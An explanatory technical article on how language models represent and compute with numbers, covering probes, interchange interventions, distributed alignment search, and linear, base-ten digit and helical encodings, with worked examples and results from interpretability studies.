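# How Language Models Represent and Compute with Numbers: Evidence from Causal Interventions

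## How interventions test whether a model uses a number

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions fit a very large body of text, and in the process the network gains some ability to add without anyone programming it to. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for looking inside such networks, measured how often four open models correctly add two one- or two-digit numbers. Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, was right 96 per cent of the time, Google's Gemma-2 2B 65 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B 37 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, from 2019, scored zero.

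A language model gets from the prompt "17+25=" to the answer "42" through long chains of multiplications and additions on lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe those chains as an algorithm a person could follow. For arithmetic, this means asking where the model holds the operands (the numbers that go into the operation, here 17 and 25), whether it forms a carry (the 1 carried to the tens column because 7+5 is 12), and which of these quantities the answer depends on. To test that dependence, researchers intervene by changing an activation in the middle of a run to see what happens to the answer.

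### Inside a transformer

The four models are transformers, which read and write text in tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a number. Llama-3.1 has a single token for each two-digit number, so it reads "17+25=" as four tokens: "17", "+", "25" and "=". Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into digits, so they read it as six tokens.

For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model that Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took apart. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. The model then works through its layers in order (Alpaca has 32), and every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer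 perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. At position $i$, one layer amounts to

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} a(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad \text{then} \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score becomes the next token.

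Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, which limits where a sum can be. The position of "17" never receives anything about 25. The position of "25" can receive 17 through an attention head, and the position of "=", where the model has to produce the answer, can receive both. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. The attention heads bring both numbers to the "=" position, and the MLP in the second layer adds them. With the rest of the network cut away, this path gives the right answer for 99.94 per cent of pairs. The network is tiny and trained on one task, so it is weak evidence about Llama, but it gives a simple example of how attention and MLPs can divide the work.

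Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a single vector there is a sum of many contributions. In the simplified model in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the vector at one position after two attention heads is a sum of eight terms, four for tokens and four for their positions. Each term lies in its own subspace, or set of directions in activation space, and a later head can use one term without the others. So 17, 25 and a carry could all share a vector, and an experimenter who wants to change only the carry has to find its directions first.

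### Probes

The simplest way to look for a quantity is to train a probe, a small model that reads the quantity from activations. A probe for the carry can be a single formula, $p(\text{carry}=1)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $h$ is the activation and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on examples with known carries sets $w$ and $b$. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trains probes on Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models to read the carry that comes into a column and the column sum, which is the sum of the digits in one decimal place before adding any carry.

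Such a probe may get the carry right on every problem even if the model never uses a carry. Suppose an activation holds the two ones digits, 7 and 5, as plain magnitudes along two directions. A linear probe can identify every carry correctly by adding the two values itself and checking whether the total exceeds 9.5. Even when the model did compute the quantity, the information may be left over from earlier processing and no later computation may use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), an earlier review, explains that a probe establishes a correlation between activations and a property but doesn't show whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions.

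A probe's accuracy does not reliably show whether a model uses a number. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately at the objects' positions, but replacing the activations there does not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations does change the answer, even though probes recover little about the count.

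*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) directly tests whether the direction found by a carry probe controls the carry. The experimenters pushed activations along that direction on 73 arithmetic problems that both versions of a model solved. If the direction controlled the carry, this should have shifted the model towards the answer with the carry toggled. It did so no more than equally large pushes in random directions orthogonal to the probe's. The paper concludes only that this direction is not enough to control the answer, even though the carry can be read from it, and not that the carry is irrelevant.

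### Addition as a causal model

An intervention needs a prediction to test, and the prediction comes from a hypothesis about the algorithm. Researchers state the hypothesis as a causal model, a set of variables in which each one follows from others by a fixed rule. School addition of two two-digit numbers, with digits $X_{10}X_1$ and $Y_{10}Y_1$, looks like this:

| Variable | Rule | Value for 17+25 |
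|---|---|---|
| Operand digits | taken from the prompt | 1, 7 and 2, 5 |
| Ones column sum $S_1$ | $X_1+Y_1$ | 12 |
| Carry $C$ | 1 if $S_1>9$, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Ones digit of the answer $O_1$ | remainder of $S_1$ after division by 10 | 2 |
| Tens column sum $S_{10}$ | $X_{10}+Y_{10}$ | 3 |
| Answer | $10\,(S_{10}+C)+O_1$ | 42 |

Mueller and colleagues test a model of this kind on Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B, with the column sums folded into the other rules.

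Other causal models give the same answers as the school algorithm. A network could look up 17+25 in a memorized table, or add the two magnitudes in one step without any columns. All three methods produce 42, so testing on correct sums cannot distinguish them. Changing an intermediate variable can distinguish them. Setting the carry $C$ to 0 in the school algorithm, with everything else unchanged, makes the answer 10·3+2, or 32, while the one-step adder has no carry to change.

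### One interchange intervention in full

Activation patching means replacing an activation from one run of the model with the activation from another run and observing the output. (Some authors also use the term for setting activations to zero or adding noise.) An interchange intervention is activation patching with a predicted output, obtained by making the same swap in the hypothesized algorithm. It replaces an activation in the model's run on one prompt, the base input, with the activation from its run on another, the source input. Mueller and colleagues use 17+25 as the base and 30+47 as the source.

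In 30+47, the ones digits sum to 0+7=7, so the algorithm computes a carry of 0. When the algorithm runs on 17+25 with the carry $C$ fixed at that 0, the ones digit is still 2, because it depends only on 7 and 5. The tens digit is 1+2+0=3, so the algorithm predicts 32.

To make the swap in the network, the experimenter picks a layer, a token position, and a subspace thought to hold the carry there. The experimenter runs the model on "30+47=" and records the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. The experimenter then runs the model on "17+25=", overwrites the same part at the chosen layer and position with the recorded values, leaves all other directions unchanged, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model writes 32, it has responded to the swap as the algorithm does.

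A wrong sum is therefore the successful outcome. It also matters which wrong sum appears, since every quantity that the patch might have moved has its own signature:

| What the patch moves from 30+47 into 17+25 | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 42 |
| The carry (0) | 32 |
| The ones column sum (7), and the carry with it | 37 |
| The tens column sum (7) | 82 |
| The tens digit of the answer (7) | 72 |
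| The second operand (47) | 64 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

One 32 could be luck, so researchers repeat the test over many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{\Pi\leftarrow\Pi(s)}(b)=A_{C\leftarrow C(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$, $N$ is the network with its subspace $\Pi$ set to the source's values, and $A$ is the algorithm with its carry $C$ set to the source's carry. The bracket is 1 when the outputs of $N$ and $A$ agree and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues first discard every pair in which the unpatched model gets either sum wrong, because the algorithm describes only correct addition.

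*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the underlying theory, in which an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network when interventions on the two have matching effects. IIA measures how closely these effects match. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the match on the tested pairs but does not establish an exact one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) stresses that IIA compares only final outputs, so it does not measure the algorithm's inner variables.

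### Distributed alignment search

Finding the subspace is the hard part, because a variable need not line up with individual coordinates of the activation. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a network of two hidden units that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" if the hidden values add up to more than 1.8. Input (0, 1) gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28.

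Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and the intervention transfers the first argument from source to base. The algorithm predicts "true". Swapping the first hidden unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the test fails. Undoing the 20-degree rotation first makes each coordinate equal to one of the inputs. Swapping the first coordinate there and reapplying the rotation gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network answers "true". The network therefore does have the algorithm's structure, but the first test missed it by swapping values in the wrong coordinate system.

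Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the right rotation from data:

1. Run the model on the base and on the source, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the same layer and position.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the coordinate system without stretching it.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
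4. Rotate back with $R^{\top}$, insert the result into the base run, and let the model finish.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the predicted answer becomes more probable.

The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. For 17+25 with source 30+47 the training target is "32", and $R$ is the only thing that can change to bring it about. If the columns of $Q$ are the $k$ directions that $R$ picks out, steps 2 to 4 reduce to

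$$h' = h_b + QQ^{\top}(h_s-h_b),$$

so the patch moves the base activation towards the source activation, but only within the chosen subspace. It is then enough to learn the $k$ directions and not the full matrix. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines DAS in this compact form, and Mueller and colleagues also train it this way, with $k=16$ for the carry and about 30,000 pairs.

DAS leaves the choice of $k$ to the researcher. For an activation with 1,024 coordinates one would in principle have to repeat the search 1,024 times, and in practice people try a handful of sizes and may miss the right one. Boundless DAS, from Wu and colleagues, learns the size along with the rotation. It places a lower boundary $b_1$ and an upper boundary $b_2$ on the rotated coordinates and gives coordinate $i$ the weight

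$$m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right).$$

A coordinate with weight $m_i$ takes that fraction of its value from the source and the rest from the base. The boundaries are soft at the start of training, so gradient descent can move them. They sharpen as the temperature $\beta$ falls towards zero, and at evaluation every coordinate comes entirely from either the source or the base. In the successful runs on Alpaca, where the task was to decide whether a price lay within a given range, each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the space.

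DAS can miss a variable that exists. Both versions look for linear subspaces, and the network might store the carry in a curved arrangement that no rotation isolates. A successful search can also mislead. In BERT, an older language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal"). But a second rotation inside that subspace split it almost completely into the identities of the two words, so it held the two inputs side by side rather than the relation between them. A "carry" subspace could likewise hold copies of the two ones digits that later layers use only for the tens digit, and the patched answer would still be 32.

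### Which pairs to test

The meaning of an IIA score depends on the pairs of prompts used. Some tests use only pairs that flip the carry. In one example from Mueller and colleagues, the original problem is 27+64=91 and the altered one is 21+60=81. If the altered problem's carry is put into the original, the algorithm predicts 81. But 81 is also the answer to the altered problem, so a patch that copies the whole answer, or just its tens digit, passes the test as well as one that copies the carry. The pair 17+25 and 30+47 separates these possibilities, because copying the carry gives 32, copying the tens digit gives 72, and copying the whole answer gives 77. Mueller and colleagues found a subspace in Llama-3.1 8B that looked like the carry when tested on carry-flipping pairs but failed on random pairs. They concluded that it probably held the tens digit of the answer.

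Pairs of problems with the same carry test whether a patch changes more than the carry. For example, 17+25 and 38+46 both have a carry of 1, so patching the carry from the second problem into the first should leave the answer at 42. A patch that also transfers the tens digit produces 82 and fails. But a patch that has no effect passes every test of this type. Of the hundred combinations of two ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two problems with random digits have different carries about half the time (2·0.45·0.55=0.495). A patch with no effect therefore gets an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.5 on random pairs, and a score of 0.55 is only slightly better.

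It helps to report the two kinds of pairs separately. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) generalizes this by dividing input pairs into those where the hypothesis predicts well and those where it does not, then looking for the distinction that the hypothesis lacks. In longer additions, changing one carry can change several digits of the answer. For example, removing the carry from the ones column in 57+46=103 gives 93, because the tens column no longer overflows. Problems in which the toggled carry changes only one digit of the answer are easier to interpret.

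### Controls

Testing a random subspace of the same size shows what the score would be without any learning. When Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation in Alpaca with random ones, IIA at one of the best locations fell from 0.83 to 0.53. A stricter variant trains DAS on a network with random weights. Geiger and colleagues found that IIA stayed at chance in small random networks but rose above it once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Given enough directions, gradient descent can find some that happen to change the output in the desired way.

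At the opposite extreme, patching the full vector replaces every coordinate at a position, which tests whether anything there affects the answer. At the "=" position after the last layer, this patch must change the answer from 42 to 77, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. Where the full patch gives 77, patching a useful carry subspace should give 32. If the full patch has as high an IIA as the subspace patch, the search has isolated nothing. If the full patch leaves the answer at 42 but the subspace patch changes it, the subspace effect may be an illusion.

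Ablation removes information without supplying an alternative. A researcher can replace the subspace's values with their average over many problems. If the subspace holds the carry, the model should then get tens digits wrong but still get ones digits right. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model has another way to compute the tens digit. Ablations also have faults, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes two measures for assessing them: completeness, or how thoroughly the intervention removes or alters the target property, and selectivity, or how well it leaves other properties unchanged. Setting activations to zero has a further problem, because the network may never produce that value.

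Finally, held-out pairs guard against overfitting. The rotation matrix for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, enough to fit chance patterns in the training pairs. The test should therefore use new operands and preferably new wording, such as "The sum of 17 and 25 is:" after training on "17+25=". Wu and colleagues found that Boundless DAS reached up to 69 per cent IIA on a LLaMA-7B with random weights, about the same as always guessing the most common label. When the inputs and instructions changed, the random model's IIA dropped to zero, while the trained Alpaca's barely fell.

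## How a number's value is encoded: linear, base-ten and helical subspaces

To replace only the 17 in "17+25=", an experimenter has to know how the activation encodes it. Researchers have proposed three forms. A number could be a point on a line, with larger numbers further along it. It could be a set of positions on circles, one circle for each decimal digit. Or it could combine a position on a line with positions on several circles that repeat at different intervals, which gives a helix. Each proposal comes with a formula and an intervention, but the standards for a successful intervention differ greatly.

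### Magnitude along a line

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, looked for a direction $w$ in the residual stream that gives a number's size. They asked LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", with operands of 2 to 10 digits. For each layer they trained a probe by ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights:

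$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_x\big(\log_2 x-w\cdot h_x-b\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $h_x$ is the activation at the last token of the number $x$. The probe's target is $\log_2 x$ rather than $x$ because the values range so widely. Doubling $x$ adds 1 to the target, so 37 maps to 5.21, 74 to 6.21 and 148 to 7.21. "Linearly" in the title means that the probe is a linear function of the activation, not that consecutive numbers are equally spaced. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses the same logarithmic target.

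The probe's predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and much better than predictions of a random number unrelated to the prompt. But at every layer, fewer than half of them came within 1 per cent of the true value. For 5,678, that margin includes every integer from 5,622 to 5,734, so even a prediction within it would be too imprecise for exact addition. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units did no better.

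To test whether the model uses the magnitude, Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's activations in layers 14 to 19 along the probe direction for the answer. The model gave a larger answer in 73 per cent of cases, far more often than under a control push. But any larger answer counted as a success. In one example the answer to 2936+3519 went from 6455 to 12515, which no hypothesis about the encoding predicts. The experiment shows that the direction affects the size of the answer, but it doesn't show that the model calculates with positions on a line.

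Another of their experiments is evidence against the linear account, at least for operands in Mistral-7B, which reads each digit as a separate token. They ran the model on 5678+1234 and patched in activations from a run with 9999 in place of 5678. A probe can read the value of the whole number at the last digit of 9999. If later layers used that value, patching that position at layer 8 should give 9999+1234=11233. The model output 6913, which is 5679+1234, so the patch had changed only the last digit. Patching the position of the 5 gave 10912, which is 9678+1234. A probe can also read an operand's value at every later position in the prompt, but patching the words there had almost no effect on the answer, except at the last token, where the answer forms.

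The spacing of numbers along the line depends on how the line's direction is chosen. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, had models copy numbers close to successive powers of ten and projected the activations onto a single direction. They measured the factor $\beta$ by which the gaps grow from one power of ten to the next, which is 10 for even spacing and 1 for logarithmic spacing. When they chose the direction with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, $\beta$ was 0.83 in LLaMA-2-7B and 1.05 in Mistral-7B, close to logarithmic. When they chose the direction that best tracked the known values, $\beta$ was 2.62 in LLaMA-2-7B. In Mistral-7B it was 14.87 with a standard deviation of 8.28, which is compatible with even spacing.

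AlQuabeh and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which they replaced the numbers with random letter strings of matching length. In Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings also fell into order along a line, with nearly the same compression as the numbers ($\beta$ of 0.53 against 0.54), though the line explained only about half as much of the variation. Some of the apparent number line may therefore reflect string length.

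*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between whole activation vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, so it did not have to choose a direction. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences in logarithm explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for differences in value. The logarithm also fit better in every layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct that counted for the test. Cacioli treats this as settling a dispute between AlQuabeh's logarithmic account and Zhu's linear one, but Zhu's probe was already logarithmic. The test could hardly have detected a code for the ones digit, because every number above 9 in the set except 15 ends in zero.

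Cacioli then pushed activations along the direction for log magnitude while a model compared two quantities. The effect was 4.1 times that of random directions in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern in the distances between activations is weakest, but only 1.2 times in later layers, where the pattern is strongest. These distances were therefore a poor guide to where the model uses magnitude.

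### One circle per decimal digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that models make in addition. When language models get 132+238+324+139 wrong, they are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than numbers closer to the correct sum of 833, such as 831 or 834, which a calculator that added noisy magnitudes would sometimes give. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and often it wasn't the ones digit.

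This suggested that the model stores each digit separately. Levy and Geva proposed that a digit $t$ in base $b$ corresponds to a point on a circle:

$$\mathrm{circle}_b(t)=\big[\cos(2\pi t/b),\ \sin(2\pi t/b)\big]$$

In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle, and 9 is next to 0. The number 375 is therefore represented by three angles, 108 degrees for the hundreds digit, 252 for the tens digit and 180 for the ones digit. For each digit position, they trained a linear probe to predict the cosine and sine of the angle, then converted the angle back into a digit. They trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the remaining 200.

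In base 10, the probes got every digit of a number right 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Accuracy stayed below 20 per cent in most other bases, although base 5 did somewhat better. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle of 2,000 positions was right less than 1 per cent of the time. Neighbouring values on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its input does not split 375 into digits.

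Their intervention turns one dial by half a circle, which adds 5 to the digit and wraps around after 9. They gave Llama 3 8B the prompt "375+0=", to which it normally answers 375. At layer 3 they removed the part of the activation that lay along the two directions of the tens probe, then put it back reversed and scaled up by a factor of 19. If the model uses the dial, the answer should be 325. They did this for every number from 0 to 999 and each of its digits:

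| Edited digit | Exactly the predicted number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Ones | 15% | 50% |

"Close" includes cases where the edited digit was off by one. A random number would be exactly right 0.1 per cent of the time, and an edit along a magnitude direction, aimed at the same target, succeeded in less than 1 per cent of cases. So the circles do influence the answer. But at least 85 per cent of the edits failed to give the predicted number, even though Levy and Geva set the scaling factor as high as they could before the model stopped producing numbers. They suggest that the model may also hold the number in other forms, or that some of the information had moved to later positions before layer 3.

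### The generalized helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined the line and the circles in one formula. They studied GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each number in that range is a single token in all three models.

To find the relevant periods, they ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 359 and measured the intervals at which the activations repeat as the number increases. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They also included a period of 100, which was strong too and is plausible in a base-ten system. The evidence for period 2 was fragile at this stage because its peak disappeared when they included the number 360. Along their largest direction of variation, the activations changed almost linearly with the number from 0 to 99 but broke sharply from this pattern at 100, so GPT-J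 seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

Their formula for the residual stream at the token of a number $a$ is

$$h=C\,B(a),\qquad B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big].$$

$B(a)$ is a list of nine numbers, and the matrix $C$ assigns each of them a direction in the activation. With one period, the points form a helix, circling around a line while advancing along it, like the thread of a screw. With four periods, four circles share the same line. Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature, which encodes a number's position within a period.

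For 37, each step on the period-10 circle is 36 degrees, so the angle is 37·36=1332 degrees, or 252 after three full turns. On the period-100 circle each step is 3.6 degrees, which puts 37 at 133.2 degrees. Period 5 gives 144 degrees and period 2 gives 180. In coordinates,

$$B(37)=[\,37,\ -1,\ 0,\ -0.81,\ 0.59,\ -0.31,\ -0.95,\ -0.68,\ 0.73\,].$$

The next table compares 37 with two other numbers. The distances are straight-line distances between points on circles of radius 1.

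| Component | 37 | 38 | 47 | Distance from 37 to 38 | Distance from 37 to 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 37 | 38 | 47 | 1 | 10 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 2 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 144° | 1.18 | 0 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 252° | 0.62 | 0 |
| Period 100 | 133.2° | 136.8° | 169.2° | 0.06 | 0.62 |

The circles with short periods separate 37 from 38. The two numbers are at opposite ends of the period-2 circle, which records whether a number is odd or even, but almost coincide on the period-100 circle. 37 and 47 differ by 10, so they share the same points on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and only the line and the period-100 circle distinguish them. Periods 2 and 5 add no information, because the ones digit already determines both positions, but they separate digits that are close together on the period-10 circle, which helps if the activations are noisy. $C$ also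 stretches the circles by different amounts, and in GPT-J the circles with longer periods tend to be larger.

GPT-J's errors are consistent with a helical encoding. Of its wrong answers to addition problems, 74 per cent are off by exactly 10. These answers still have the right position on the three short circles, whose periods are 2, 5 and 10.

### Patching in a fitted helix

To find out whether the helix keeps the part of the activation that addition depends on, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real activation with the formula's version of it. For the base input 52+25 and the source input 37+25, the test works like this:

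1. Fit $C$ by linear regression to activations at the first operand's token, using PCA to reduce them to 100 coordinates first.
2. Calculate $C\,B(37)$, the helix's version of 37.
3. Run the model on 52+25 and put this vector in place of the activation at 52.
4. Measure how far the model's score for "62", the answer to 37+25, rises.

They repeated this for 100 pairs and compared the helix with other summaries of the same activation. One kept the first nine PCA components, and another fitted a polynomial with the nine terms $a, a^2,\dots,a^9$. A third used the four circles without the line. Patching in the complete, unsimplified activation shows the largest effect one could expect. The results for GPT-J, at the most effective layer for each method, also cover five other tasks:

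| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ for $x$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

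For addition, the helix achieves 86 per cent of the effect of the full activation, against 74 per cent for PCA and 37 per cent for the polynomial. PCA is a demanding comparison because it picks the nine directions that preserve the most variation and isn't constrained to a formula. The polynomial can follow a number's overall size, but a curve of degree nine has at most eight turning points, too few to fit a wave of period 10, which has about twenty between 0 and 99. Its low score suggests that magnitude alone is not enough for addition. Leaving out the line lowers the helix's score only slightly, to 82 per cent.

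Kantamneni and Tegmark plot the corresponding results for Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B but do not tabulate the scores. In both models, the helix and the circles do better than PCA and the polynomial for most numbers of components.

Several controls support the result. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still beats PCA on the remaining 20 per cent. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers has no effect on the answer, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. Patching shows that the helix keeps most of what addition needs, and little of use remains without it, since removing the helix directions from GPT-J's activations damages addition about as much as removing the whole activation at that position.

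The helix does less well outside addition and subtraction. In three of the six tasks, plain PCA recovers more of the effect. One of them is $x-a=0$, where the model only has to repeat $a$ and the helix recovers just 68 per cent of the full effect. GPT-J's activation for a number must therefore contain something that the helix leaves out and other tasks use.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also asked why a model would need circles if it already represents numbers on a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. An $R^2$ of 0.997 over this range leaves a typical error of about 1.6 units per number, and two such errors are usually enough to make the sum round to the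 wrong integer. On a circle of period 10, by contrast, consecutive integers are 36 degrees apart. A later section discusses how the model might add two numbers by rotating these circles, which is known as the Clock algorithm.

### Probes built from waves

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, do not fix the periods in advance. Their probe first maps the activation $h$ to a list of features $z=Wh$ and then gives every number $n$ from 0 to 999 a score:

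$$\text{score}(n)=\sum_j z_j\,\alpha_j\sin(\phi_j+f_j n)$$

Training sets the frequency $f_j$, the phase $\phi_j$ and the amplitude $\alpha_j$ of each wave, and the probe's answer is the number with the highest score. Each feature in this probe is exactly one sine wave, whereas an earlier version could mix waves from a fixed set, so the result did not have to be periodic.

The wave probe was trained on six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, all below 30 billion parameters. The numbers came from ordinary texts, including recipes and medical texts, and the test used numbers absent from the probe's training data. Both versions of the probe were right more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases, and accuracy fell below 80 per cent almost only in the first and last layers. The wave probe is far more precise than a magnitude probe. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer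 also worked on most others, which suggests that the encoding changes little between layers.

In the same study, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial prompts such as bare sums, but probes trained on artificial prompts did not work on ordinary text. Much of the research on arithmetic, including Levy and Geva's digit probes and Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, relies on artificial prompts, so its findings may not hold for ordinary text.

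Štefánik and colleagues found that the codes are similar across models too. When they ranked the frequencies in the number embeddings (the vectors that the models look up for number tokens) by strength, the same 63 came top in all eight models, while random word pieces showed no such agreement. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff at which agreement was still perfect, which makes the figure less impressive. A separate comparison, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, measured whether two models place the same numbers close together. The models agreed more on numbers than on random word pieces.

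To test this encoding causally, the experimenters took multiplication and division problems that a model got wrong and constructed vectors that their wave probe would decode as the right answer. Blending these vectors into the activations corrected up to 30 per cent of the multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of the division errors, so later layers can use vectors constructed this way. These figures are upper limits, because the experimenters supplied the right answers and reported the best blending strength for each layer. The experiment also tested only how the model encodes results, not operands.

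### Numbers as strings of digits

A model learns numbers from text, where 911 may be a quantity or a telephone number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8B, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The numerical measure is $1-e^{-|\log x-\log y|}$, which works out as 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The other is edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The two can disagree sharply:

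| Pair | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 37 and 38 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 37 and 47 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 99 and 100 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 100 and 200 | 0.50 | 1 |

On average, numerical distance alone explained 61 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and edit distance alone explained 21 per cent. Together they explained 73 per cent. Writing the numbers in the prompt as int(37), which marks them as integers in programming languages, lowered the share explained by edit distance to 16 per cent. Writing them as str(37), which marks them as text, raised it to 31 per cent. Both distances still contributed in each case.

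A model could produce these similarity ratings without storing numbers in a mixed form, so Marjieh and colleagues also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the point where it is about to give its rating. The output of a probe for numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. The output of a probe for edit distance correlated at 0.65 with its target and at 0.53 with numerical distance. They did not intervene on either kind of distance information, so it is still unknown whether the string-like part affects any answer.

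There is some indirect evidence that the similarity of two numbers as strings interferes with how models compare their values. In one experiment, models had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, had a concentration closer to 785. 685 shares two digits with the target, but 791 is much closer in value. Over thousands of such problems, Llama-3.1-8B chose the option that looked more like the target 37 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02 per cent of the time. Llama's mistakes are what one would expect from such interference, but the experiment does not trace them to any particular activation.

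### Whether the accounts describe one object

For the ones digit, Levy and Geva's circle is the same as the period-10 circle of Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. Both place 37 at 7·36=252 degrees, because its ones digit is 7. The two differ for the tens digit. Levy and Geva's circle places the tens digit 3 at 108 degrees, so every number from 30 to 39 shares that point. On the helix's period-100 circle, the angle increases smoothly with the number, and the ones digit of 37 moves it 25.2 degrees past 108, to 133.2 degrees.

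A linear probe can't show whether a model has a separate circle for the tens digit or only a smooth circle, on which adding 1 is a turn of 3.6 degrees. On the smooth circle, the numbers from 30 to 39 run from 108 to 140.4 degrees. They all lie within 16.2 degrees of their midpoint, and the boundaries with the neighbouring tens digits are 18 degrees from it. A probe that turns the smooth circle back by 16.2 degrees and rounds to the nearest digit would therefore get every tens digit right, even in a model with no separate circle for it. Levy and Geva's intervention doesn't distinguish the two either, because half a turn of the smooth circle adds 50, which changes 37 to 87, and adding 5 to the tens digit gives the same number.

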